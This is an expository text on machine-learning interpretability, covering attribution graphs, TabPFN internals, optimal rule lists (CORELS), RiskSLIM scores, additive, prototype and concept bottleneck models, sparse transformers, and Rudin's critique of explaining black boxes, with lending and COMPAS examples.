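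Activation patching tests whether a component affects a network's output. Suppose a network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 when a researcher removes the debt from the application. The researcher runs the altered application again but copies in one component's signal from the original run. If the score rises to 0.5, copying that signal has restored half of the difference, (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2).

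### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how internal features influence each other and the output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to build such graphs for language models at Anthropic. These models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. The method has six steps:

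1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs from a small number of active internal features. The training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt in question, fix the attention patterns at their original values and add a correction wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is wrong. The output then matches the original exactly.
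4. Calculate each active feature's direct contribution to every later feature and to the output, by multiplying its activity by the weight that connects them.
5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, then label and group the rest by hand.
6. Suppress some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

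When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, the graph contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it produced 91. The graph correctly showed that the paths were separate, but some of its details were wrong.

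The corrections guarantee the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without the corrections, the best replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50% of cases. Those cases were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for another small language model on that study's own prompts. Because the models and kinds of prompts differ, the gap is weak evidence about which replacement model is better.

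Another measure is the share of the influence on the output that a graph can trace back to the words of the prompt. The rest comes from the corrections, which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a newer transcoder that scores 62% on this measure across 100 prompts. It scores 90% on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for explaining what feeds into the important features.

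Some graphs also miss the interesting part of the computation because step 3 fixes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking text after "(B)" led the model to answer "B", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Even a careful explanation may turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were.

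### Inside a neural network for tables

Rudin writes mostly about models that make predictions from tables of applicants or patients, rather than language models. TabPFN is a transformer for such tables. Its developers train it in advance on large numbers of artificial datasets. A lender could give it a table of past borrowers, including who defaulted, and a new applicant's details, and it would predict, without further training, whether the applicant would default. Researchers have tried models of this kind in finance and healthcare, and in 2026 several teams examined how TabPFN works inside.

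*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) uses probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal signals. The researchers gave TabPFN tables in which the label was *a* × *b* + *c*, and a probe could recover the product *a* × *b* from the middle layers. This is weak evidence for their interpretation that TabPFN multiplies before it adds, because the final answer was already readable at layer 5, no later than the product.

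They also tried to read the weights of simple linear formulas. A probe trained across separate tables failed, which suggests that TabPFN represents the same weight differently for each table. A bank therefore couldn't assume that a probe built on one loan table would show the weight of debt in another.

A probe shows only that a quantity is present. Testing whether the network uses it requires patching, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) points out. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) patched and switched off attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. On one artificial dataset, the most important head was in the first layer. Switching it off changed predictions by only 0.076 standard deviations, but that was about five times the largest effect of either of the other heads at any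 layer. On a second dataset, the most important head was near the end of the network. Because there were only two datasets, both artificial, these results don't establish where to look in a model that scores real borrowers.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful result for lending, which is that version 2 of TabPFN behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among the rows of the table, using the attention in layer 9 as the weights. Suppose that, for a new applicant, 60% of the attention goes to a borrower who defaulted, 30% to one who repaid and 10% to another who defaulted. The vote then predicts a 70% risk of default.

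Across 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFN's own. The rule met all the researchers' criteria for a faithful surrogate on 40 of the datasets. It worked best with two possible labels, as in most lending decisions. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention in layer 9 equal for all rows, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common label. So TabPFN depends on that attention pattern, although later layers may also contribute.

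The vote also helped them predict that TabPFN would be sensitive to wrong labels on typical rows. When they flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others, its accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, more than that of an ordinary neural network retrained on the same corrupted table. A bank that used TabPFN would therefore have good reason to check the records of its most typical borrowers.

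A lender could use the vote to show a rejected applicant which past borrowers counted most, but could not explain why TabPFN treated them as similar. Biloš and colleagues' best predictor of attention was the distance between rows in the previous layer, which accounts for only about half of the variation. That distance is computed from internal signals with no known meaning. The lender still could not tell the applicant whether the debt or the late payment caused the denial.

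TabPFN may have fewer steps to explain than its size suggests. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the layers in eight such models with a single linear formula plus constants. This barely changed how well the models ranked cases by risk. On a set of hospital records, TabPFN-3 did almost as well with only one layer left.

The formula does not make the model readable, because it applies to internal signals rather than to facts such as debt or age. Version 2 of TabPFN did much worse with a single layer than TabPFN-3 did, so findings about one version may not hold for the next.

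### Inspection, model explanation or something else

Probes and patching fit the survey's definition of inspection, although, unlike partial dependence plots, they need access to the network's internals.

Replacement models are harder to place among the survey's four problems. They imitate the whole network and make predictions, as a solution to the model explanation problem must, but nobody can read a model with millions of internal features. A pruned attribution graph is closer to an outcome explanation because it covers a single prompt. The vote in TabPFN is a readable rule, but unlike a surrogate tree, it can't run without the original model, because it takes its weights from TabPFN. Researchers also use what they find to change a network's behaviour, for example by editing facts it has stored. None of the four problems covers this use, since each ends with an explanation or a new model.

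Rudin's objection that an explanation may not match the model's computation applies to replacement models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different mechanism from the model's. In one case, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the transcoder merged the repeated steps and hid this reinforcement.

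Patching and switching off components largely avoid this objection, because the researcher experiments on the original network. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps still applies, because the researcher can learn that a head in the first layer matters without learning what it calculates.

Partial dependence plots fit Rudin's preferred labels, "trends" and "summaries of predictions". They are accurate as long as readers don't treat them as descriptions of how the model computes its predictions.

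A lender with a fully interpretable model can check that it never uses an applicant's postcode, but someone who has traced 70% of a network's behaviour can only say that the postcode plays no part in that 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend wording findings this way and stating how much of the network the analysis covered.

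## Building models that are transparent from the start

Transparent design uses a readable model to make the decisions, so nobody has to reconstruct afterwards what the model did. Surrogates, attributions and probes all start with a black box instead. The hard part of transparent design is finding a model that is small enough to read and still predicts well.

### The price of an extra rule

For rules and trees, Rudin describes the search for the best model *f* as:

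minimise (share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × size(*f*)

This is a version of the earlier formula for interpretable models, with λ in place of *C* and the number of rules or leaves as the penalty. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must again raise training accuracy by at least one percentage point. λ also limits the length of the best list. Predicting the more common label for everyone takes no rules and is wrong at most half the time, so a list of more than 50 rules, at 0.01 each, can never score better.

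Standard tree algorithms such as CART and C4.5 choose the question that looks best at the top, then the best next question, and never go back, instead of searching for the best whole tree. If borrowers default exactly as the lender's rule predicts, the two-leaf tree from earlier scores 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. A second question doesn't reduce its error, so an algorithm that requires an immediate improvement stops there and misses the six-leaf tree, which makes no errors and scores 0.06.

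Rudin argues that such shortcuts may produce a model with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When a model performs badly, they also leave the developer unsure whether the search missed a good small model or none existed.

There are too many possible models to find the best one by checking them all. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.8 million ordered lists of three and 25 billion of five. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, as is converting forests into small trees.

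### CORELS

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list without examining every one. It builds lists from the top down and discards opening sequences of rules that cannot lead to the best list.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.17. CORELS evaluates a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 16% of all borrowers. Every list that starts with this pair scores at least 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, because a borrower who matches an early rule never reaches the later ones. CORELS can discard all of these lists. If the pair misclassified only 14.5%, the minimum score would be 0.165, but a third rule would raise it to 0.175, so CORELS would check the two-rule list and discard all the longer ones.

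Three other facts shorten the search:

- A rule that applies to less than a share λ of the training cases can't correct enough errors to justify its cost.
- Two beginnings with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the order with fewer errors.
- If 100 borrowers have identical records and 30 of them defaulted, every possible list gets at least 30 of them wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the minimum score.

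Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, with λ = 0.005. It examined 28 million partial rule lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. The check for identical records mattered most, because without it CORELS used about 250 gigabytes of memory and still did not finish.

One of the resulting lists, which Rudin uses as her main example, reads in full:

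1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 years old and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, and anybody can see what it does. For example, it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A defendant's lawyer could object to that rule without hiring an expert to find it.

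CORELS also returns a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other list in the search scores better. On the Broward County data, it typically found the best list in about a second and spent the rest of its time ruling out the alternatives. The certificate applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions. Here, each condition combined at most two features, and Angelino and colleagues had chosen narrower age groups for young people than ProPublica used. Different age groups might allow a better list.

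The best list also depends somewhat on who is in the data. When Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping subsets, seven of the results resembled one three-rule list and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. With a smaller λ, the lists became longer and varied more.

Other programs, such as GOSDT, DL8.5 and MurTree, find optimal trees (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, 2025). Each borrower goes down only one branch below a question, so a search for the best tree can save work by treating the branches as separate problems. The program can find the best subtree for each group of borrowers and reuse it whenever another series of questions leads to the same group.

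### Scoring systems and RiskSLIM

Doctors often prefer points to rules. CHADS₂, a score that a panel of experts designed, estimates the risk of stroke from five facts:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. An 80-year-old with diabetes and none of the other conditions has two points and a risk of 4.0%.

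A developer could create a similar score from data by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, but rounding can make the score much less accurate. If ten facts about a patient each have a weight of 0.4, rounding changes all ten weights to zero, even though together they would have added 4 to the patient's score. Multiplying the weights before rounding helps, but the resulting risk estimates may still be wrong.

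RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches for the best whole-number points directly. For a person with total score *s*, the estimated risk is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), and the program solves:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened to person *i* and −1 if it didn't. The first term, called the logistic loss, is large when the model gives a high probability to the wrong outcome. In Rudin's version, each feature's points must be a whole number between −10 and 10.

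Calculating the logistic loss means going through every record, which is slow when there are millions of combinations of points to compare. RiskSLIM uses cutting planes to avoid most of these calculations. The loss forms a bowl, and a flat plane that touches the bowl at one spot lies below it elsewhere. The program calculates the real loss at a few combinations, adds a plane at each, and uses the planes as a quick-to-calculate lower limit for all the others. It can then discard groups of combinations whose lower limit is already worse than the best score found.

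Earlier cutting-plane methods solved a whole-number problem in full after adding each plane, and these problems became exponentially slower to solve. RiskSLIM instead adds its planes during a single search. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of records, although more features can make the search much harder.

The certificate helps people who set requirements for a score. If a hospital insists on at most five features and the best possible score performs badly, the certificate shows that the requirements are too strict for the data. Ustun and Rudin used the method with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score for predicting seizures in intensive care. Rudin also describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding, removing and rounding variables, before RiskSLIM helped.

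Small whole numbers limit what a score can express. In RiskSLIM's formula, each point multiplies the odds of the event by about 2.7, whereas each CHADS₂ point multiplies them by about 1.5. In RiskSLIM, a fact that raises the odds by half would therefore have to get either no points or at least one, which would overstate its effect.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

An additive model can represent more gradual effects. In place of fixed points, it has a curve for each feature:

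score = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

β₀ is a constant, and *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the height of feature *i*'s curve for this person. A lender's curve for debt could stay flat up to $10,000, rise steeply to $30,000 and then level off. To explain a decision, the lender reads one value from each curve and shows how they add up.

Explainable boosting machines, which researchers at Microsoft developed, learn these curves from small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains that the program first fits a small tree to a single feature, such as debt. It then fits another tree to the next feature to correct the remaining errors, and goes through all the features many times. Each tree uses one feature, so all the trees for debt add up to a single curve. The program repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

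A sum of separate curves cannot represent every pattern. One lender in an earlier example multiplied debt by the number of late payments, so each late payment added 1 to the score of someone who owed $10,000 and 4 to the score of someone who owed $40,000. A curve for late payments would have to add the same amount in both cases. Explainable boosting machines can therefore include terms for pairs of features, which a developer can display as a coloured grid. But twenty features form 190 pairs, so a model that included all of them would be hard to read. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, also lists interactions between variables among the things that make additive models hard to interpret.

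*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of what people can learn from reading such a model. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

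The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers rejected the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned.

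Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on these data. It also gave asthma patients a lower risk, and it showed similar effects for heart disease and chest pain. But doctors could see and change all three effects in this model. They could remove the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

A test on patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, as with the word "portable" in X-ray images, so the case is good evidence for reading a model as well as testing it. But doctors recognised that the effect was misleading from their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, not from the model itself. They might not have noticed an equally misleading effect that sounded plausible.

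Changing one term can also leave the same information elsewhere in the model. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an explainable boosting machine to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex was its fourth most important feature. They then tuned the training settings to narrow the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. Sex fell to tenth place, and the model ranked people by income almost as well as before. The model now relied less on sex directly, but other features, such as marital status, may still have separated men from women.

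### Prototype networks

Rules, points and curves suit tables with meaningful features, but the individual pixels of a photograph mean little on their own. For images, Rudin's group proposed a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, and tested it on birds and cars (Chen, Li and colleagues, *This Looks Like That*, 2019).

The first layers are those of an ordinary image network, and turn each region of the photograph into a list of numbers, *z*. The next layer contains prototypes. Each prototype *p* is also a list of numbers and comes from one region of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network calculates the similarity between each region and each prototype:

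similarity = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)]

Here *d* is the distance between *z* and *p*, and ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match gives a similarity of 9.2, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps the similarity of the best-matching region. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. A photograph gets a high score for "clay-coloured sparrow" if its parts closely match that species' head, throat and feathers.

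This comparison, unlike a saliency map, is part of the calculation that produces the label. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, but are harder to train.

The similarities are faithful to the model, but the pictures can still mislead people about what the network treats as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues changed photographs in ways people could not see, and the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. They also found that JPEG compression, which barely changes how a photograph looks, could change the similarities. The network measures distance between lists of numbers produced by many layers of calculation, and that distance need not agree with human judgement.

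Rudin's complaint about saliency maps therefore applies to prototypes too. A user can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched their colour, their shape or the blurred leaves behind them. The highlighted region is also only approximate, because each list of numbers can depend on pixels well outside the region.

Nauta and colleagues suggested one remedy in *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2021). They change the colour, texture or shape in a photograph and measure how much each change affects its similarity to a prototype. If removing the colour barely matters, the network probably matched on something else. This is useful, but it is a post-hoc explanation, which the model was supposed not to need.

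Another remedy is to give users a choice of networks. Donnelly (2026), in *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, developed a way to build many accurate prototype networks at once. If a user notices that a network relies on the background, they can reject that reasoning and switch to one that avoids it, with little loss of accuracy. The user still has to notice the problem, which is difficult if the prototype shows a bird's head and the background together.

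### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models use words instead of example pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced them in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the model, *g*, predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and the second part, *h*, predicts the label from those concepts alone:

label = *h*(*g*(*x*))

For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, and *h* then recalculates the severity. To train such a model, developers usually need images already labelled with every concept.

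The concept scores can carry information that isn't reflected in their names. Suppose a lender's model reads application letters and scores the concept "stable job" from 0 to 1. Among applicants with stable jobs, it might give homeowners 0.81 and renters 0.84. A person would read both scores as "stable job", but *h* could use the difference to treat renters worse. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), and found that a model could predict labels better than chance even from concepts unrelated to those labels.

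The first part can also go wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues used attribution methods in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) to see which pixels affected each concept, and found that the pixels often did not correspond to the concept's name. This is weaker evidence than the leakage experiments because the attributions may themselves be wrong.

Rounding every concept to yes or no stops most of the leakage. In the lending example, 0.81 and 0.84 would both become 1. But the model is then less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something important. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, recover some of the accuracy by letting the predicted concepts depend on each other and by adding a few unnamed concepts. The unnamed concepts reduce leakage through the named ones, but nobody can tell what they represent, so part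 of the model is a black box again.

### Readable language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale, since no list of concepts covers everything that people write about. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) inserted a layer of named concepts into models that classify text, and these were about as accurate as ordinary models. To generate text, they had to add a second layer of unnamed units beside the concepts. They trained this layer to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible, so that changing a concept would reliably change the text. Users can read and adjust the named concepts, but all other information still passes through the unnamed units.

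In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a network's own connections readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made it easier to trace what the unit did.

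To measure the benefit, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with the rest of the network held fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 components and nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled such circuits and left the rest of the network running, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

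The researchers' account of another circuit predicted a mistake they had not looked for. The circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, the average should become too weak, and the model should close the list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would be unlikely to predict such a specific failure.

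At a given total size, removing more weights makes these models easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the models larger improves both interpretability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's work, even though the tasks were chosen because they seemed simple.

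They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate each model's signals into the other's. This could help people understand existing models without replacing them. But the sparse model would then be a surrogate, so researchers would have to check whether it works the same way as the original.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), suggests that most of a sparse model is still unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

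| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but roughly nine in ten still had none. The descriptions show only when a weight matters, such as near words like "shouted", and not what it does. By the standard of Rudin and colleagues, these transformers are at best partially interpretable.

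### Do readable models need explaining too?

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) objects that even small trees can give longer reasons than necessary. People usually explain a tree's decision by reading the path from the first question to the label, but some of the conditions on that path may be irrelevant.

The lender's six-leaf tree denies an applicant with high debt, no late payment and a short history, and its path includes all three as reasons. But high debt and a short history are enough for a denial, so the absence of a late payment is irrelevant. Four of the six paths contain a redundant condition like this, and half of all applicants follow one of them.

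Izza and colleagues prove that, for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths that are arbitrarily longer than the reasons they contain. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and from programs that guarantee optimality. They conclude that trees should not be called interpretable if "interpretable" means that the explanations are short.

A redundant path still describes the computation correctly and includes only features the tree used, whereas a surrogate might include features the original model ignored. But a redundant path can mislead an applicant about what matters, and a doctor who reads one with unnecessary symptoms may overlook the important ones.

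A computer can remove the extra conditions quickly. It drops one condition from the path and checks every leaf that the remaining conditions allow. If all those leaves have the same label, the condition was unnecessary. In the example, high debt and a short history lead to a denial with or without a late payment, so the computer removes "no late payment". It then repeats the test for the other conditions. The conditions that remain form a sufficient reason that comes from the model itself, without sampling or a surrogate.

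McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, go further and rewrite the whole tree. Their method turns the lender's tree into a formula made up of the three conditions given earlier, each a pair of risk facts that is enough for a denial. Because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the questions, different trees that make the same decisions become the same formula, and a missing answer matters only if it could change the decision. If an applicant's debt level is unknown, the original tree can't get past its first question, but the formula still denies a loan to someone with a late payment and a short history.

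The shortest formula may leave out some valid reasons, because two conditions can together cover every case that a third describes. McTavish and colleagues therefore offer a longer version that lists every valid reason.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticize the method but not its aim. They show that rewriting some trees takes exponential time, and that the program could classify two equivalent trees as different unless its steps run in a fixed order. They provide faster algorithms that avoid both problems. McTavish and colleagues expect their own method to be efficient for trees with few leaves, so the dispute matters less for these trees, which are also the ones people can read.

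Linear models have a different weakness. If high debt and late payments always occur together in a bank's data, a model can use either one, as before, or a mixture of both. These three models give every past borrower the same score:

- 2 × debt
- 2 × late payment
- 5 × debt − 3 × late payment

In the third model, late payments lower the predicted risk. A manager who reads the weights as facts about borrowers would draw a different conclusion from each model, though all three fit the data equally well.

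Rudin accepts that correlated features make many kinds of model unstable, but sees this as an advantage because an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense from several equally accurate ones, or add constraints without losing accuracy. She also notes that the weights of a purely predictive model do not describe causes. Zapata Gonzalez agrees that a readable model only shows how it uses correlations, and recommends combining additive models with a diagram of what causes what, so people can also ask what would happen if something changed.

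This reply answers the charge that the weights are false, since each set correctly describes its own model. But the choice between models can still do harm. A rule that late payments must never lower the risk would exclude the third model, but not the first or second. Those two would give different predictions for the first applicant with high debt and no late payments, and the bank's past data could not show which was right.

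## Whether explanations of a black box can be trusted

The weights of a transparent model may mislead people about the world, but they correctly describe the model. An explanation of a black box may fail to do even that, which is the centre of Rudin's case against explaining black boxes. Her argument has four steps:

1. A completely faithful explanation would equal the black box, so people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
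2. Every other explanation therefore misdescribes the black box in some cases.
3. The people who rely on the explanation can't tell which cases these are.
4. They therefore can't trust the explanation, and can't trust the black box either.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with a black box on 90% of cases. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

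### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The one-in-ten figure covers the cases where the two models disagree. Anyone who sees both outputs can find these errors by comparing them. Errors are harder to find where the models agree, because the surrogate may have used different features to reach the same answer.

Suppose the lender's applicants come equally from two postcodes, and living in the first one matches having high debt for 90% of applicants, whatever their other facts. The lender's model never reads the postcode. The rule "deny everyone from the first postcode" still agrees with the model 70% of the time. For the 90% whose postcode matches their debt, the rule gives the same answer as "deny everyone with high debt", which agrees with the model in 75% of cases. For the other 10% it gives the opposite answer, which agrees in 25%:

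0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%

The rule's fidelity is 70%, but the reason it gives is false every time.

A more elaborate false rule, "Deny if at least two of these hold: the first postcode, a late payment, a short history", has an even higher fidelity of 95%, because a mismatched postcode changes the answer only when exactly one of the other two facts holds. "Deny everyone with high debt" is based on a feature the model does use, but its fidelity is only 75%. Anyone who chose between these two rules by fidelity would pick the false one, and an applicant who believed it might move house and get turned down again.

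Someone who can query the model can expose the mistake by changing only the postcode and seeing that no decision changes. SHAP programs that draw missing features independently do this automatically and would give the postcode a share of zero. It may not be possible to expose the mistake from past decisions alone, especially if the data don't include debt.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake. In its 2016 study of COMPAS, ProPublica fitted a linear model that predicted people's risk scores from their race, age, criminal history and a few other factors. It reported that, after accounting for the other factors, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

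Rudin objects that the race term belongs to ProPublica's model and may have no counterpart in COMPAS, and she suggests that this is the main flaw criminologists found in the analysis. A simplified example shows how such a term can arise. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and gives 6 points to people aged 20 and 2 points to people aged 30 or 40. Half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. This linear model reproduces every score:

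score = 8 − 0.2 × age + 2 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

The model has perfect fidelity, yet it adds two points for belonging to group A, although the real score ignores the group. A straight line can't follow the bend in the age curve, so the group term corrects the error. ProPublica's model was more elaborate and put age into three bands, but race could still stand in for any feature that the model handled crudely or lacked. COMPAS appears to have a bent age curve, and ProPublica lacked most of the questionnaire answers.

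ProPublica has a good reply to part of this. Its reporters wrote that the COMPAS questionnaire did not ask about race, so they were not simply claiming that the software takes race as an input. Their best-known finding needs no explanation model, because it compares scores with whether defendants later reoffended. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

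Guidotti and colleagues repeat this second finding in their survey as evidence of a strong ethnic bias. They don't rely on the linear model, so Rudin's objection doesn't apply to the finding. But unequal error rates can't show that COMPAS uses race, since a score based only on age and criminal history could produce the same gap. Rudin is right about what the linear model can show, but she has not answered the complaint about the unequal error rates, which would be just as serious if the formula were public.

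### Incomplete but true explanations

Rudin's argument first assumes that people could use an exact explanation in place of the black box. They should if it is readable. But exact equivalents are often too large to read, like the circuit that Shi and colleagues derived from a small network. A computer could still use that circuit to find reasons for the network's answers, so an exact equivalent can help explain a network without making it unnecessary.

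The second step is weaker, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "High debt and a late payment guarantee a denial" is true of the lender's model, even though it doesn't cover applicants without both. Omissions necessarily make an explanation wrong only if people present it as a copy of the whole model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that local explanations are separate tools that can reveal details a global account would miss.

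Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are false. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Andrés Páez's point that scientists gain understanding from idealisations and thought experiments that are literally untrue. Physics students, for example, learn a lot from surfaces without friction. This is a fair reply to the claim that a false explanation must be useless. But physicists know what the frictionless surface leaves out and roughly when it matters, while a doctor reading a saliency map usually doesn't know what the map leaves out or when that matters.

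Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on them anyway. They concede a problem with this, using the example of a manager who cites a lack of budget when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money won't change the manager's mind. Similarly, an applicant who pays off a debt because of an unfaithful explanation may not change the decision.

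Rudin's last step is from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. That doesn't follow if people have other evidence that the black box works. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can show that an opaque method is reliable without explaining it, much as people can learn to trust a microscope without knowing its optics. But Doboszewski and Elder would trust such methods only where independent methods check the results.

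High-stakes decisions about people often don't meet that condition. A lender can compare predictions with repayments on the loans it made, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky has nearly the same saliency map for the correct label as for "transverse flute". She says this happens because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same whichever label is being explained. The maps could therefore look convincing even for a network that is always wrong. This is a single case, however, and experiments are needed to measure how often explanations go wrong.

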